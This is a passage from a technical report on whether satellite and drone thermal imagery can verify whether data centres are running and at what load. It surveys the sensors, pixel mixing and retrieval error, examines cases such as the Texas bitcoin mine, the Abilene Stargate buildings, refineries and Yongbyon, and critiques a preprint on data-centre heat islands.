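| VanZyl-1 and 2, from Hydrosat | Longwave | Tens of metres | Varies with location | Varies | Commercial |
| OroraTech's satellites | Longwave and midwave | About 200 m | Varies with fleet size | Day and night | Commercial and government |

No instrument in the table combines fine detail with frequent, free, well-calibrated measurements. Landsat comes closest to a scientific record of individual sites, but it passes in mid-morning, when the sun is already heating roofs and car parks. Night images would avoid direct sunlight, but current USGS software cannot convert them to surface temperatures because it needs a daylight image to adjust the emissivity for vegetation. Analysts can do the conversion themselves using atmospheric data from USGS. The next reprocessing should include night scenes.

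ECOSTRESS can observe the same site at different hours because it is mounted on the space station, which does not pass at a fixed local time. This could help an analyst find the hours when a site's heat stands out, but it makes consecutive images harder to compare. The daily instruments pass at regular hours and leave fewer gaps in cloudy weather, but their pixels are larger than most campuses.

NASA planned to retire Terra and Aqua in late 2026 and early 2027, which would end the daily MODIS record after more than two decades. Spaceflight Now's *Avio launches pair of climate monitoring European spacecraft* (2026) reported the September launch of another Sentinel-3 satellite, which should help keep that daily series going.

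HotSat-2 belongs to SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images. Its predecessor, HotSat-1, had a midwave imager with 3.5 m resolution, according to ESA's *HotSat-1 Overview*, and worked only from June to December 2023. A verifier who had built a baseline from HotSat-1 images would have had no new ones for more than two years. SatVu (2026) announced on 30 March that HotSat-2 had reached orbit and that its launch was the first of two planned for the year.

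Press accounts conflict on whether the second launch, HotSat-3, has taken place. The National reported that HotSat-3 launched in April and that the first images followed two months later, but on 29 April SatVu still said the satellite would join the fleet "later this year". The newspaper probably meant HotSat-2, which launched at the very end of March. ADS's *SatVu releases first light imagery from HotSat-2* (2026) dates its first published images to 7 May, and SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) dates the start of its commercial service to late June. HotSat-3 is best treated as planned, since its launch is unconfirmed.

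The National also reports a claim by SatVu's chief technical officer that the images are detailed enough to see inside pipes and buildings. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a thermal camera records radiation from the outermost layer of a surface, and conditions inside can only be inferred from how warm that surface is. The same article describes SatVu's cameras as 30 times more powerful than Landsat's. This is roughly the ratio of their resolutions, 3.5 m and 100 m, so it refers to spatial detail and does not mean that SatVu measures temperature 30 times more accurately.

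The other commercial fleets have different purposes. Hydrosat, which launched its two VanZyl satellites in 2024 and 2025, mainly serves agriculture. OroraTech specialises in wildfires, and four satellites with its technology went into orbit for the Greek government in 2026, according to the Greek news site LiFO. Fires are hundreds of degrees hotter than their surroundings, so a sensor that detects them very well may still be unable to measure a 1 K difference on a roof. The Spanish company Aistech launched two thermal satellites, Hydra 2 and Hydra 3, in 2026, according to Europa Press's *Aistech Space completa el lanzamiento de Hydra 3, su segundo satélite comercial*.

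States may have better instruments than any of these. The National reports that the United States is thought to operate powerful thermal satellites whose images it shares only with its closest intelligence partners. If so, an American verifier might not need commercial images but could have trouble showing its evidence to others. Commercial images are easier to share, and any party to an agreement could in principle buy them.

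### Planned systems

| System | Expected | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| HotSat-3 and later HotSats | HotSat-3 planned for 2026; later dates open | More frequent midwave images at high resolution |
| TRISHNA (France and India) | Late 2020s | Medium-resolution surface temperatures |
| LSTM (the EU's Copernicus programme) | Late 2020s | Medium-resolution surface temperatures |
| Landsat 10 (United States) | Early 2030s | 60 m resolution and, in the current design, five thermal bands |
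| EAGLE-TIR (United States) | 2030s | Medium-resolution surface temperatures and emissivity |

Landsat 10 would help most with roof emissivity, because its extra bands would let the Survey measure it at the time of each image. The designers have not yet finalized those bands.

Commercial plans are larger and less certain. SatVu has spoken of eight satellites, but Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* gives ten, with up to 20 passes a day. Aistech hopes to have 48 by 2030. SatLeo Labs, an Indian start-up, intends to supply temperature data almost in real time, mainly for urban heat, crops and wildfires (Kuthunur, 2026, *India's SatLeo Labs wants to build a 'thermometer for Earth' in space*). A verification scheme that began today could not rely on any of these fleets reaching its planned size.

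### Mixed pixels

The resolution of an instrument determines how much of a site's temperature excess survives in the image. If equipment with a temperature excess of ΔT fills a fraction f of a pixel, the pixel's temperature rises by about

ΔT_pixel ≈ f × ΔT

A pixel averages radiance, not temperature. This hardly matters for temperature differences of about 10 K within the pixel, but it matters a great deal when exhaust outlets are hundreds of degrees hotter than their surroundings, especially in the midwave infrared, where a small hot spot can dominate the pixel.

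In the 100 MW example, equipment with a 10 K excess covers one tenth of the campus. A 3.5 m pixel covers about 12 m², so many pixels lie entirely on the equipment and show the full 10 K. A 100 m pixel covers 10,000 m². If the equipment is spread evenly over the campus, it fills a tenth of each such pixel, and the reading is 1 K. A 1 km pixel covers 1,000,000 m², five times the area of the campus, so the equipment fills 2% of it and the reading falls to 0.2 K.

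These values depend on the layout and on where the pixels fall. If all the equipment stood in one block, it could nearly fill two Landsat pixels and raise their readings by much more than 1 K. A pixel boundary through the middle of the block would spread the same heat over more pixels. MODIS pixels also vary in size from day to day. At the edge of the field of view, a pixel grows to about 2 by 5 km, and the 0.2 K shrinks to 0.02 K.

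Landsat's effective resolution is somewhat coarser than 100 m. Its measurements are spaced 100 m apart, but optical blur mixes radiation from a wider area into each one, and Arab and colleagues give the width of the blur as about 200 m. The Survey then interpolates the measurements onto a 30 m grid so that they line up with Landsat's other bands. On that grid, the imaginary campus appears to contain about 220 temperature readings, but it really contains about 20, and because of the blur even those are not independent. An analyst who treated all 220 as separate measurements would greatly overstate the precision of their average.

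HotSat's resolution is fine enough that many pixels would fall on the cooling equipment, which removes most of the dilution. But each pixel might fall on a fan blade, a casing or a gap between units, which have different emissivities, so the image shows where the heat comes from more reliably than it shows the exact temperature.

### Sensor noise and retrieval error

Sensor noise and retrieval error are easy to confuse. Sensor noise is the random variation in the readings when nothing on the ground has changed. Retrieval error is the difference between the calculated surface temperature and the true one, including errors from the atmospheric correction and the emissivity.

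Calibration in orbit puts the sensor noise of Landsat 8 and 9 below 0.1 K, well inside the mission requirement of 0.4 K. The temperature files store values in steps of about 0.003 K, but that step size comes from the file format and is not a measure of the sensor's precision.

Retrieval error is much larger. Arab and colleagues cite an evaluation of the current Landsat 8 product that found land temperatures 0.52 K too low on average, with a scatter of 1.0 K. Over lakes and coastal water, where the emissivity is well known, temperatures were 0.24 K too low on average, with a scatter of 0.53 K. Other researchers found that Landsat temperatures were too high, by 0.3 to 1.0 K over land and by as much as 2.4 K over water. These studies used different sites and methods, so some disagreement is expected. An earlier version of the product, with data from Landsat 5 and 7, had a root-mean-square error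 of 2.2 to 2.3 K over land.

A 1 K excess in a Landsat pixel is about ten times the sensor noise but no larger than the retrieval error in a single image. An analyst's ability to detect it depends largely on how much of the error stays the same from image to image. Comparing the site with its surroundings removes most of the atmospheric error, and comparing the same roof over time removes part of the emissivity error. The remaining error changes with both place and time, for example when rain wets a roof or the operator repaints it.

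Arab and colleagues also tested the planned improvements, using 6,182 pairs of satellite and reference temperatures. For Landsat 8 and 9, the revised single-channel method reduced the average bias by about 0.34 K. The split-window method had an overall bias of −0.93 K, and its temperatures at desert dunes and a forest site were more than 2 K too low on average. That last result needs some caution because the researchers calculated the reference temperatures at those sites from the satellite data with assumed emissivities, which may have favoured the single-channel method. At two desert stations in Namibia, the split-window method agreed better with measurements from instruments on the ground.

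At most of the test sites, the single-channel temperatures were too low on surfaces cooler than about 290 K and too high on warmer ones. These errors exaggerate the difference between cold and hot surfaces, and between winter and summer. An analyst following a site through the seasons could mistake part of this exaggeration for a real change in the site's temperature excess, and subtracting the temperature of a cooler field nearby would not fully remove it.

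The product also gives an uncertainty for every pixel, but this is not always reliable. The current version increases the uncertainty near clouds, and the software sometimes mistakes bright ground, such as coastal sand, for cloud. A white roof might cause the same mistake, which would make the stated uncertainty too high.

Published validation figures are probably too optimistic for data centres. Arab and colleagues used clear scenes and removed outliers, and their reference sites were lakes, coastal water, grassland, cropland, gravel plains, sand dunes and a redwood forest, with no buildings. Scientists choose such sites because they are uniform over a large area and have a stable, well-known emissivity. A data centre's roof has neither quality.

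## What thermal images of working sites have shown

Few thermal images of data centres are public, and most come from companies that sell such images. The images are fairly good evidence that particular sites, or parts of sites, were running, but none came with an estimate of load in megawatts. Thermal images of refineries, a gas plant, a substation and nuclear reactors add to the evidence, and analysts have followed some of the reactors for years. However, refineries and reactors are generally easier targets than data centres.

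The table sorts the main observations by the question they help to answer.

| Question | Site | Instrument and date | Publisher's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it running? | Bitcoin mine, Rockdale, Texas | HotSat-1, 2023 | Some equipment active, some dormant |
| Is it running? | First two buildings at Stargate Abilene, Texas | Drone, probably late 2025 | Both fully operational |
| Is it running? | Hermanos Díaz refinery, Cuba | HotSat-2, April 2026 | Refinery active again |
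| Is it running? | Reactors at Yongbyon, North Korea | Several satellites, 2015 onwards | On or off at particular dates |
| How much is it doing? | Jamnagar refinery, India | HotSat-2, spring 2026 | Below full capacity |
| How much is it doing? | Gorgon gas plant, Australia | HotSat-2, spring 2026 | At 50% of capacity |
| No clear answer | QTS Atlanta 1 data centre | Landsat 8, early 2022 | Warmer than its surroundings |
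| No clear answer | Gunsan substation, South Korea | Landsat 8 and 9, 2022 | Warmer than the air on every date |

The analysts already knew where each site was, so these cases don't test whether infrared can find a hidden data centre. The table has no row for the fourth question, how much computation a site does, because no one has answered it with a thermal image.

### A bitcoin mine in Texas

The best-known satellite image of a working data centre shows a bitcoin mine, where specialised computers earn digital currency by making enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle. SatVu (2025) released the image on 16 December and gave the location as Rockdale, Texas, but did not name the operator. According to the Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, Riot Platforms owns a 700 MW mine in the town, and this is probably the site in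 the image.

SatVu described the activity in the image as "near-real-time", but HotSat-1 had taken the image in 2023, about two years before the public saw it.

The image shows separate warm areas over rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and SatVu concluded that parts of the site were active and others dormant. This is reasonable, because neighbouring units of the same type have the same weather and roughly the same emissivity, so one that is much warmer than the next is probably running at a higher load. The image is weaker evidence of whether the computers are active. A cold chiller may be switched off because the others provide enough cooling, and a connected transformer stays somewhat warm even if the servers it supplies are idle.

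SatVu published the image without temperatures or a time of day. The 700 MW figure is the mine's reported size and does not come from the image. Nobody appears to have compared the image with the mine's power draw at the time.

SatVu's sales claims go further. Its head of business development told Payload (*SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*) that the images can reveal when a data centre turns on its air conditioning or a substation starts to give off heat, which investors would like to know before the operator announces it. This is plausible, since a site warming up for the first time produces about the largest thermal change an analyst could hope for. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) adds that heat signatures shift with workload and that an image can help test an operator's capacity claim. Both would matter a great deal to a verifier, but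 SatVu offers no measurements to support either claim.

Thick cloud blocks infrared radiation, so a midwave camera can't provide the oversight "regardless of weather" that the same article promises. UP42, which resells the images, allows for up to 100% cloud cover in high-priority orders, according to its product page, *SatVu*.

### Data centres in Atlanta and Abilene

A student study examined Landsat 8 images of QTS Atlanta 1, a large data centre in Georgia, taken from January to June 2022. The site was visibly warmer than the buildings and roads around it, which the study presents as a sign of excess heat from the data centre. That heat may be the cause, but by the time of Landsat's mid-morning pass, the sun alone can make a large roof warmer than its surroundings. The study had no image of the same roof with the servers off, no similar warehouse for comparison and no figure for the load.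 Its planned next step, following several data centres over time, would be more informative.

The images from Abilene are more detailed, though they come from a drone. SynMax, a company that sells data on energy infrastructure, flew a thermal camera over the first two buildings of the Stargate campus. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* reports that every heat-exchanger module on both buildings was warm and the modules looked similar. SynMax concluded that both buildings were fully operational.

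The evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that heat was reaching all the cooling equipment on both buildings. A warm heat exchanger looks the same whether the chips are training a model, answering users' questions or running a throwaway test program, so the images cannot be, as SynMax calls them, "definitive evidence of live AI workloads" on a particular model of Nvidia chip. SynMax itself expects the first heat from the next two buildings to come from testing before the handover. It took the chip model from the developer's announcement.

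The load figure has a similar origin. SynMax's 240 MW for the two buildings is the sum of their reported capacities, 120 MW each, and was not measured from the drone images. The images also do not show which reported starting date is right, because they were taken after both. The developer, Crusoe, gave 30 September 2025, while an industry database gave 31 July.

SynMax is also unclear about which cooling equipment it photographed. It quotes Crusoe's statement that the heat leaves through air-cooled chillers, but then calls the equipment dry coolers. The outdoor coils of chillers and dry coolers can run at different temperatures for the same load, so an analyst who confused them would misread the image.

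SynMax says its drones provide verification that satellite imagery cannot, while SatVu sells satellite images for much the same purpose. Each has a commercial reason for its position. Comparing drone and satellite images of the Stargate campus in Abilene could help settle the matter, and the satellite image may already exist. UP42's product page shows a HotSat-2 image of "a data center in Abilene, Texas", but the caption gives no campus name, date or interpretation. If the image shows Stargate, anyone with the original data could check whether the coolers that looked warm from a drone also stand out in the satellite data.

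A search in October 2026 found no other HotSat-2 image of a data centre. The SatVu images that appeared in the press in the second half of the year showed other industries. The National's *Oil pipeline damage to be tracked by heat-sensing satellites* (2026) describes images of two Saudi refineries, and SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns* mentions one of a fuel and chemical plant in South Africa. By October, HotSat-2 had been in commercial service for only about three months, so more images of data centres may follow.

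### Refineries and a gas plant

SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), which presents the first images released from HotSat-2, comes closer to answering the third question than anything the company has published about data centres. The images show three energy sites. The satellite photographed the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on 25 April, two days before the Cuban government announced its first refined products from domestic crude oil. The Jamnagar refinery in India was "not running at full capacity", and the Gorgon plant in Australia, which liquefies natural gas for export, was at 50%.

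The Cuban case is the best supported, because the government's announcement gives some independent confirmation that the refinery was running. The image predates the announcement, but SatVu published its interpretation on 7 May, ten days after the announcement, when it already knew about the restart. The case therefore did not test whether an analyst could have identified the restart before it was announced. Heat alone also could not have shown that the crude oil was Cuban.

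SatVu's 50% figure for Gorgon is the nearest thing to a load estimate in this set of images, but SatVu does not explain how it arrived at it. The plant has three production lines, so counting the warm ones would give a third or two thirds. SatVu may have used a more elaborate method or information from elsewhere, or it may have meant the figure loosely. Nobody outside SatVu can judge the figure without knowing the method or the plant's output that night.

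Heat can also mislead analysts about whether a site is working. In 2023, a fire shut down the Al Zour refinery in Kuwait. HotSat-1 images showed less activity at the plant afterwards, but its flare, the stack where a refinery burns off unwanted gas, was still active two weeks later, according to The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026). An analyst who looked only for the hottest point would have concluded that the refinery was working normally. Heat from a data centre's backup generators could cause the same mistake.

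Gas flares are the only target for which scientists routinely calculate a quantity from infrared images. A group at the Colorado School of Mines uses night images from the VIIRS instruments to work out a flare's temperature and radiant heat, and then how much gas it is burning. Its record for one gas terminal in Texas runs from 2012 to 2021. The method works because a flame is extremely hot and radiates a substantial part of its heat straight to the sky. At the imaginary 100 MW data centre, only about 1% of the heat left as extra radiation, so success with flares is weak evidence of how well the method would work there.

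### A substation in South Korea

Transformers warm up as they carry more current, so a substation seems a promising place to look for signs of load. Choung, Jang and Jo (2024), in *Monitoring Electrical Substations Using Landsat Surface Temperature*, used 28 Landsat images from 2022 to monitor a substation at Gunsan. They calculated its surface temperature on each date and subtracted the city's air temperature.

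The surface was warmer than the air every time, by 3.2 to 17.7 °C and by 8.8 °C on average. Over the year, the difference seems to follow sunshine much more closely than electricity use. It averaged 4.6 °C over six images in January and 13.8 °C over three in May, although South Korea generally uses more electricity in January. The load on a single substation can differ from the national pattern, and the researchers had no load data to check this. They suggest that stronger spring sunshine and the site's hard, bare surfaces contributed.

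Two images taken a week apart show the problem. On 3 April the surface was at 21.0 °C and the air at 7.0 °C, a difference of 14 °C. On 10 April the surface was almost unchanged at 21.3 °C, but the air had warmed to 17.1 °C, so the difference was only 4.2 °C. An analyst who took the difference as a measure of load would have reported that load had fallen by 70%.

Choung and colleagues conclude that the difference was larger in spring than in summer, but their only image from June to August, taken on 22 June, shows the largest difference. They also used an emissivity formula that gives about 0.99 for almost any surface, which is too high for a yard full of metal equipment.

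The researchers acknowledge several other limits. Cloud left them with few images, and they ignored wind and humidity and did not measure the ground around the substation. The last omission matters most here because, without a control site, there is no way to tell how warm the same slope would have been with the transformers switched off. The study shows that Landsat can produce a temperature series for a substation, but the series contains no identifiable trace of the load.

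### Reactors at Yongbyon

The longest public record of this kind of monitoring concerns Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear research centre. It closely resembles the arms-control case because North Korea does not let inspectors in and outsiders want to know what is running. The site has an older reactor, which analysts call the 5 MWe reactor after its electrical output, and a newer experimental light water reactor. It also has a laboratory that extracts plutonium from used fuel and a plant that enriches uranium in electrical centrifuges.

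The reactors have given the clearest results, because they release much of their heat into a river. In spring 2021, Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, used a control for comparison and found strong signs that the 5 MWe reactor was off. That autumn, ordinary satellite photographs showed water flowing out of the reactor. Beyond Parallel used thermal images from September to November to show that the water was warm, and so concluded that the reactor was running. Visible confirmation came in January and February 2022. Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon* describes a semicircle of open water around the discharge pipe in an otherwise frozen river.

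Analysts used similar evidence when the light water reactor appeared to start up in late 2023. SatVu's *Use case* (2024) recounts that HotSat-1 photographed the site in October, November and December. *North Korea’s Pursuit of an ELWR* (2024), from the North Korea specialist publication 38 North, combines evidence of a warm electrical switchyard with evidence of a continuous flow of warm water. The warm water makes the switchyard evidence much more convincing, since a switchyard can be warm for other reasons. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) reports that a university project using HotSat-1 images also judged a dormant North Korean reactor "now likely operational". The two findings are not fully independent, because both relied on the same satellite, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate,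 had already pointed to a start in October.

*Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (Burkhard and Bridges, 2025) gives the newer reactor's nominal heat output as 100 MW, the same as the load of the imaginary data centre. Most of the reactor's heat leaves in one stream of water, whereas the data centre's leaves mainly in moving air. Water also has a uniform, well-known emissivity. The reactor results are therefore good evidence about data centres that discharge warm water into a river or the sea, but much weaker evidence about the majority, which use fans or towers.

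Burkhard and Bridges also report the IAEA's later assessment that the reactor ran steadily until early August 2025 and has probably been off since. Satellite images show no discharged water, which is consistent with a shutdown. Analysts who know where a site discharges its cooling water can sometimes learn almost as much from an ordinary photograph as from a thermal image.

The buildings at Yongbyon are more like data centres than the reactors are, but the thermal evidence from them is much less clear. In summer 2015 the roofs at the plutonium laboratory looked warm, which 38 North's *Checks and Balances* (2016) attributes to sunshine on dark roofs. The warmth faded as the weather cooled, which would not have happened if the laboratory had been working continuously. The analysts took a stronger pattern in February 2016 more seriously, because there is much less sunshine to explain a warm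 roof in a Korean winter.

The centrifuge plant is the nearest equivalent of a data centre, a large building full of electrical machines that run for months at a time. 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Facility* (2017) reports increased heat there between September 2016 and June 2017, which could have meant either that the centrifuges were running or that workers were carrying out maintenance. Five years later Beyond Parallel described the plant, along with the laboratory and a research reactor, as "occupied, but not necessarily operational". A verifier checking a data centre's declared shutdown could expect the same ambiguity, because a building with the lights and heating on can be warm while its servers are off.

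Beyond Parallel has also used the record to check whether diplomacy affected activity at the site. It found that the 5 MWe reactor and the centrifuge plant were still running before the American and North Korean leaders met in Singapore in June 2018, and that the reactor paused at some point between that meeting and the next one in February 2019. An AI agreement might call for a similar check for changes in activity around a politically important date.

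Beyond Parallel later tested the method more systematically by comparing 29 Landsat images, covering about two years, with the periods when others had reported the facilities to be operating. Strong thermal patterns coincided with reported operation in some cases, but at the start of the series Beyond Parallel warned against judging a facility's status from thermal images alone. This is the closest any of these examples comes to validation, but it relied on other people's assessments of whether a facility was on, because no one outside North Korea has its power records.

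### Comparison with metered power

A short search of websites, news reports and research preprints in October 2026 found no satellite thermal estimate of a data centre's load that anyone had publicly checked against metered power. Companies and governments may have made such comparisons privately. SatVu sells to defence and intelligence customers, who would have little reason to publish any they made.

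Hindsight is a problem in nearly all the published cases. Before SynMax interpreted its images of Abilene, it knew that the buildings were supposed to be running, and the analysts studying Yongbyon had photographs and IAEA statements. Other evidence makes a conclusion about one site more reliable, but it makes it hard to say how often the thermal images alone would have given the right answer. None of the publishers reports a test in which an analyst classified sites without knowing which were running, so there is no error rate for even the simplest judgement, whether a site is on or off.

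A proper test of load would need meter readings for the times when the satellite passed, at several different loads, and an analyst who saw the images before the readings. It could use Landsat's free archive rather than a new satellite, and any operator that has kept its power records could compare them with images from past years.

Bitcoin mines in Texas are a good place to start because many of them shut down when electricity is expensive and restart a few hours later, so thermal images would show the same equipment at very different loads. But prices tend to peak on very hot or very cold days, so the test would have to separate the effect of a shutdown from the effect of the weather.

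## Surface temperature before and after a data centre opens

Operators rarely publish power readings, but the dates their data centres opened are easier to find. Researchers can therefore look for server heat by comparing surface temperatures before and after a data centre opens. *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, preprint, March 2026) makes this comparison for thousands of sites. It reports that the land surface warms by about 2 °C on average when a data centre starts operating, and that the effect reaches up to 10 km away.

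Servers give off far too little heat to explain the rise in surface temperature after a data centre opens. Critics blame new roofs and car parks, which explain more of the rise but not all of it. If server heat were the cause, even free satellite data with 1 km pixels could show whether a site was running.

### How the comparison worked

Marinoni and colleagues used MODIS surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024, reconstructed on a 500 m grid. MODIS has 1 km pixels, so the finer grid presumably comes from statistical modelling. It is unclear which dataset they used, because the work they cite for it describes a 250 m product for Europe, as the blogger Andy Masley points out in a long critique of the preprint. The researchers averaged the readings by day and then by month, and removed the seasonal cycle and outliers without explaining how. They also give no separate results for day and night,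 which would have helped to distinguish solar heating from server heat.

The sites came from a database of more than 11,000 data centres, which the researchers credit to the International Energy Agency. They left out sites in dense urban areas, where factories, heating and traffic also affect surface temperature. This left 8,472 sites, and 6,733 data points after they discarded unusable records. The filter can still keep a site where an industrial estate grew up around the data centre. The researchers call all the sites "AI hyperscalers", but according to Judge, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, which advises the data-centre industry, most are smaller facilities of around 10 to 20 MW that predate the AI boom.

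For each site, the researchers counted months from the date it started operating, but they don't say what counts as a start. Masley lists several possibilities, from the first server switched on to the certificate that allows people to occupy the building, and these could be many months apart. The rise in temperature is then

Δ = T₀ − (T₋₁ + T₋₂ + … + T₋ₖ)/k

where T₀ is the average surface temperature in the opening month and the other terms are the averages for the k months before it. For the headline result k is 60, so the comparison is with the previous five years. The researchers repeated the calculation for the ten months on either side of the opening, and for ground at increasing distances from the site.

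| Reported result | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Average rise of 2.07 °C | Over the data centre |
| Smallest and largest rises of 0.3 and 9.1 °C | Over the data centre |
| Rise of 1.5 to 2.4 °C at most sites | Over the data centre |
| Average rise of 1 °C | Up to 4.5 km away |
| 30% of the full rise, or about 0.6 °C | About 7 km away |
| Outer limit of the effect | 10 km away |

Some press reports got these figures wrong. Slashdot's *AI Data Centers Can Warm Surrounding Areas By Up To 9.1C* applied the most extreme value to the land around the data centre, but that value is for the data centre itself. It also said the rise fell by 30% at 7 km, where the preprint has a fall to 30%. A fall of 30% can't be right, because it would leave a rise of about 1.4 °C at 7 km, more than the average at 4.5 km. TechRadar's *'Like many small fires'* said the team had allowed for global warming, but the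 preprint describes no such correction. With a five-year baseline, that omission probably adds only about 0.1 °C.

The preprint also says that up to 343 million people live within 10 km of a site and could be affected. Masley notes that the researchers do not seem to have checked whether the 10 km circles around sites overlap, so they may have counted some people more than once. A revised version dated 1 April left the main figures unchanged. The work had still not been peer reviewed when Judge wrote about it in July.

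### Roofs and paving in place of fields

Building on a field changes its surface temperature even if the servers never run. Plants cool the ground by shading it and releasing water vapour, whereas asphalt and many roofs get hot in the sun. Masley calculates how much built area would produce the reported rise. A 500 m grid cell covers 250,000 m². If buildings and paving are 20 °C warmer than grass, 25,000 m² of them raise the cell's average by 2 °C, and 112,500 m² raise it by 9 °C. Both are plausible areas for a data centre with its roads and car parks. The 20 °C difference applies to sunny days, though, so it would take a larger built area to produce the same rise in a monthly average that included nights.

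Judge likewise argues that concrete roofs and car parks are enough to account for the reported warming. Chris Preist of the University of Bristol, quoted by Slashdot, was more cautious and called for research to separate the heat of computation from the heat of the building. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data centers are so hot their ‘heat island’ effect is raising temperatures*, reported the objection but attributed the warming to the energy needed to construct a building. The critics attribute it to sunlight, which the finished surfaces absorb for as long as the building stands.

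A rise of 2 °C is not unusual for built-up land. *Monitoring changes in Landsat thermal features in urban and non-urban interfaces* (Shi, Barber and colleagues, 2026) reports average surface heat-island intensities of 3.4 °C in Wuhan and 3.3 °C in Brasília between 1986 and 2023. These figures are for cities rather than a single building and its car park, so they support the objection only in a general way.

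New construction could also explain why the reported warming fades slowly with distance. Data centres need roads, power lines and fibre connections, which also attract warehouses and housing, so the land a few kilometres away may have gained buildings in the same years. Marinoni and colleagues use the Bajío region in Mexico as an example in their preprint, citing its many data centres and a surface warming of about 2 °C over twenty years. Masley replies that the region also received $37.6 billion of foreign investment during much of that period, nearly two thirds of it for manufacturing.

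Construction can also cool the surface. The study of twelve data centres near Tokyo used 13 years of satellite images and compared the data-centre sites with sites without one. Harper reports that the surface became 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler during the day after the data centres started operating, because their modern roofs reflect more sunlight than the fields they replaced. So Masley's assumption that a building is always hotter than grass is too simple.

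Some of the cooling near Tokyo could be an emissivity error. If the temperature product still assigned the old field's emissivity to a new roof, an error of 0.03 would make the roof look about 2 °C too cool. But the same error would appear in the night readings, where the study found almost no change, so it can't explain all of the cooling unless server heat cancelled it at night.

### A jump in a single month

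Land-cover change does not easily explain the sudden temperature rise in the preprint. The average jumps by about 2 °C in the opening month and then stays roughly level. Builders normally clear the ground, pour concrete and add a roof over many months, so the surface should change gradually and mostly before the opening.

The preprint's other baselines make the problem worse. If construction had already warmed a site by 2 °C a full year before it opened, the opening month would be no warmer than the average for the previous 12 months and 1.8 °C warmer than the average for the previous ten years. Yet Marinoni and colleagues found an average rise of 2.03 °C with the 12-month baseline and 2.12 °C with the ten-year one. Taken literally, these figures mean that nearly all the warming happened within the opening month.

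Server heat doesn't fit this pattern either. Operators usually fill a data centre over months or years, as Judge and Masley note, so the load should be small in the first month and the temperature should keep rising as it grows. Inaccurate opening dates would make the jump harder to explain, because if many were wrong by a few months in either direction, averaging thousands of sites would turn a sharp jump into a slope.

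Masley first suggested that builders add the roof and car park last. He dropped the claim about roofs after people who knew more about buildings objected, and now calls the graph a "deep mystery".

The cause may be the data processing. One of Masley's readers noticed that the baseline in the formula moves forward each month. Ten months after a lasting jump, ten of the 60 baseline months would be warm, so the reported rise should have shrunk from 2.07 to about 1.7 °C. The line would stay level only if the baseline were fixed or the surface kept warming.

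The smallest rise, 0.3 °C, is also suspicious. Surface temperatures vary from month to month with the weather. If that variation had a standard deviation of 1 °C and every site had truly warmed by 2 °C, about 150 of 6,733 sites would have had an opening month cooler than their baseline. The researchers may have discarded such sites as outliers, or smoothed the variation away when they reconstructed the data. Either could be reasonable, but judging that requires the underlying temperature series.

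### Whether the servers release enough heat

Even if the measured warming is real, a data centre's energy use limits how much of it the servers could cause. The heat from a 100 MW site comes to 100 W/m² if spread over 1 km², but only about 0.3 W/m² over a circle of 10 km radius, which covers 314 km². The surface radiates an extra 5.8 W/m² for each kelvin of warming, so a rise of about 0.05 K would balance the heat spread over the circle. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that all the heat reaches the ground and that the warmed ground loses none of it to the air. For a site of 10 to 20 MW, the limit over the same area is about 0.005 to 0.01 K.

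The same calculation in reverse gives the heat needed to produce the reported warming. If the surface is at least 1 °C warmer everywhere within 4.5 km, the warm area covers 64 km² and radiates an extra 370 MW. That is roughly 18 to 37 times the total heat from a site of 10 to 20 MW, without counting the warming farther out. According to Harper, the Tokyo study similarly calculated that large regional rises would take 6 to 43 times more heat than the facilities can release.

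Masley calculates this for a smaller circle, of 1.6 km radius, where he reads a rise of 1.5 °C from the preprint's graph. He also counts the heat that the ground loses to the air, which brings the total loss to at least 10 W/m² for each degree of warming. Keeping the surface 1.5 °C warmer would take at least 15 W/m², but a 100 MW site could supply only 12.5 W/m² even if all its heat went into the ground. He guesses that 2 to 5% of it does, which would warm the surface by 0.02 to 0.05 °C.

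The Arizona State University researchers also measured warm air reaching 500 metres, far less than the preprint's 10 km, even though their sites were larger than most of the preprint's.

The preprint's regional example of Aragón, in Spain, fails by a much wider margin. Marinoni and colleagues say the surface there has warmed by about 2 °C, departing from the trend in neighbouring provinces. Some of that rise may be general warming, but Aragón covers about 47,700 km², so warming all of it by even 1 °C would increase the heat it radiates by some 280 GW, several times Spain's peak electricity demand. Masley blames wind and solar construction, including a 650-hectare solar cluster, but that cluster covers only about 0.01% of the region. If the warming extends across Aragón, neither data centres nor this construction is big enough to explain it.

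Energy limits don't rule out every effect of a data centre on nearby land. Masley mentions drained groundwater and plants damaged by construction dust. Either could warm the ground by reducing evaporation, and the sun would supply the energy. This warming would not indicate the site's load.

The limits also do not exclude warming directly over the cooling equipment. If a 15 MW site had 3,000 m² of equipment with a temperature excess of 10 K, the same proportions as the imaginary 100 MW site, the average over a 500 m cell would rise by 0.12 K. Warming of that size from server heat is physically reasonable, but it is about a seventeenth of the average rise in the preprint.

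### What the lead author has said since

Andrea Marinoni has continued to defend the result. In an interview with Fanpage.it, *Avete caldo?*, he says the rise of about 2 °C persists across different climates and regions. TecnoAndroid's *Data center e IA scaldano il suolo* quotes him as calling the effect systematic rather than an anomaly at a single site. This consistency would be evidence against a local cause, such as one unusually hot roof, but not against land-cover change, because every new data centre needs a building.

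Marinoni points to diesel generators as an explanation for the extreme cases of 9 °C, since data centres in places with unreliable electricity have them nearby. Generators give off a lot of heat while they run, but most of their exhaust rises into the air, and warming an entire 500 m cell by 9 °C would take at least 13 MW of heat reaching the ground, averaged over the month. The preprint contains no data on generators, so this explanation is untested.

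### Linking temperature to load

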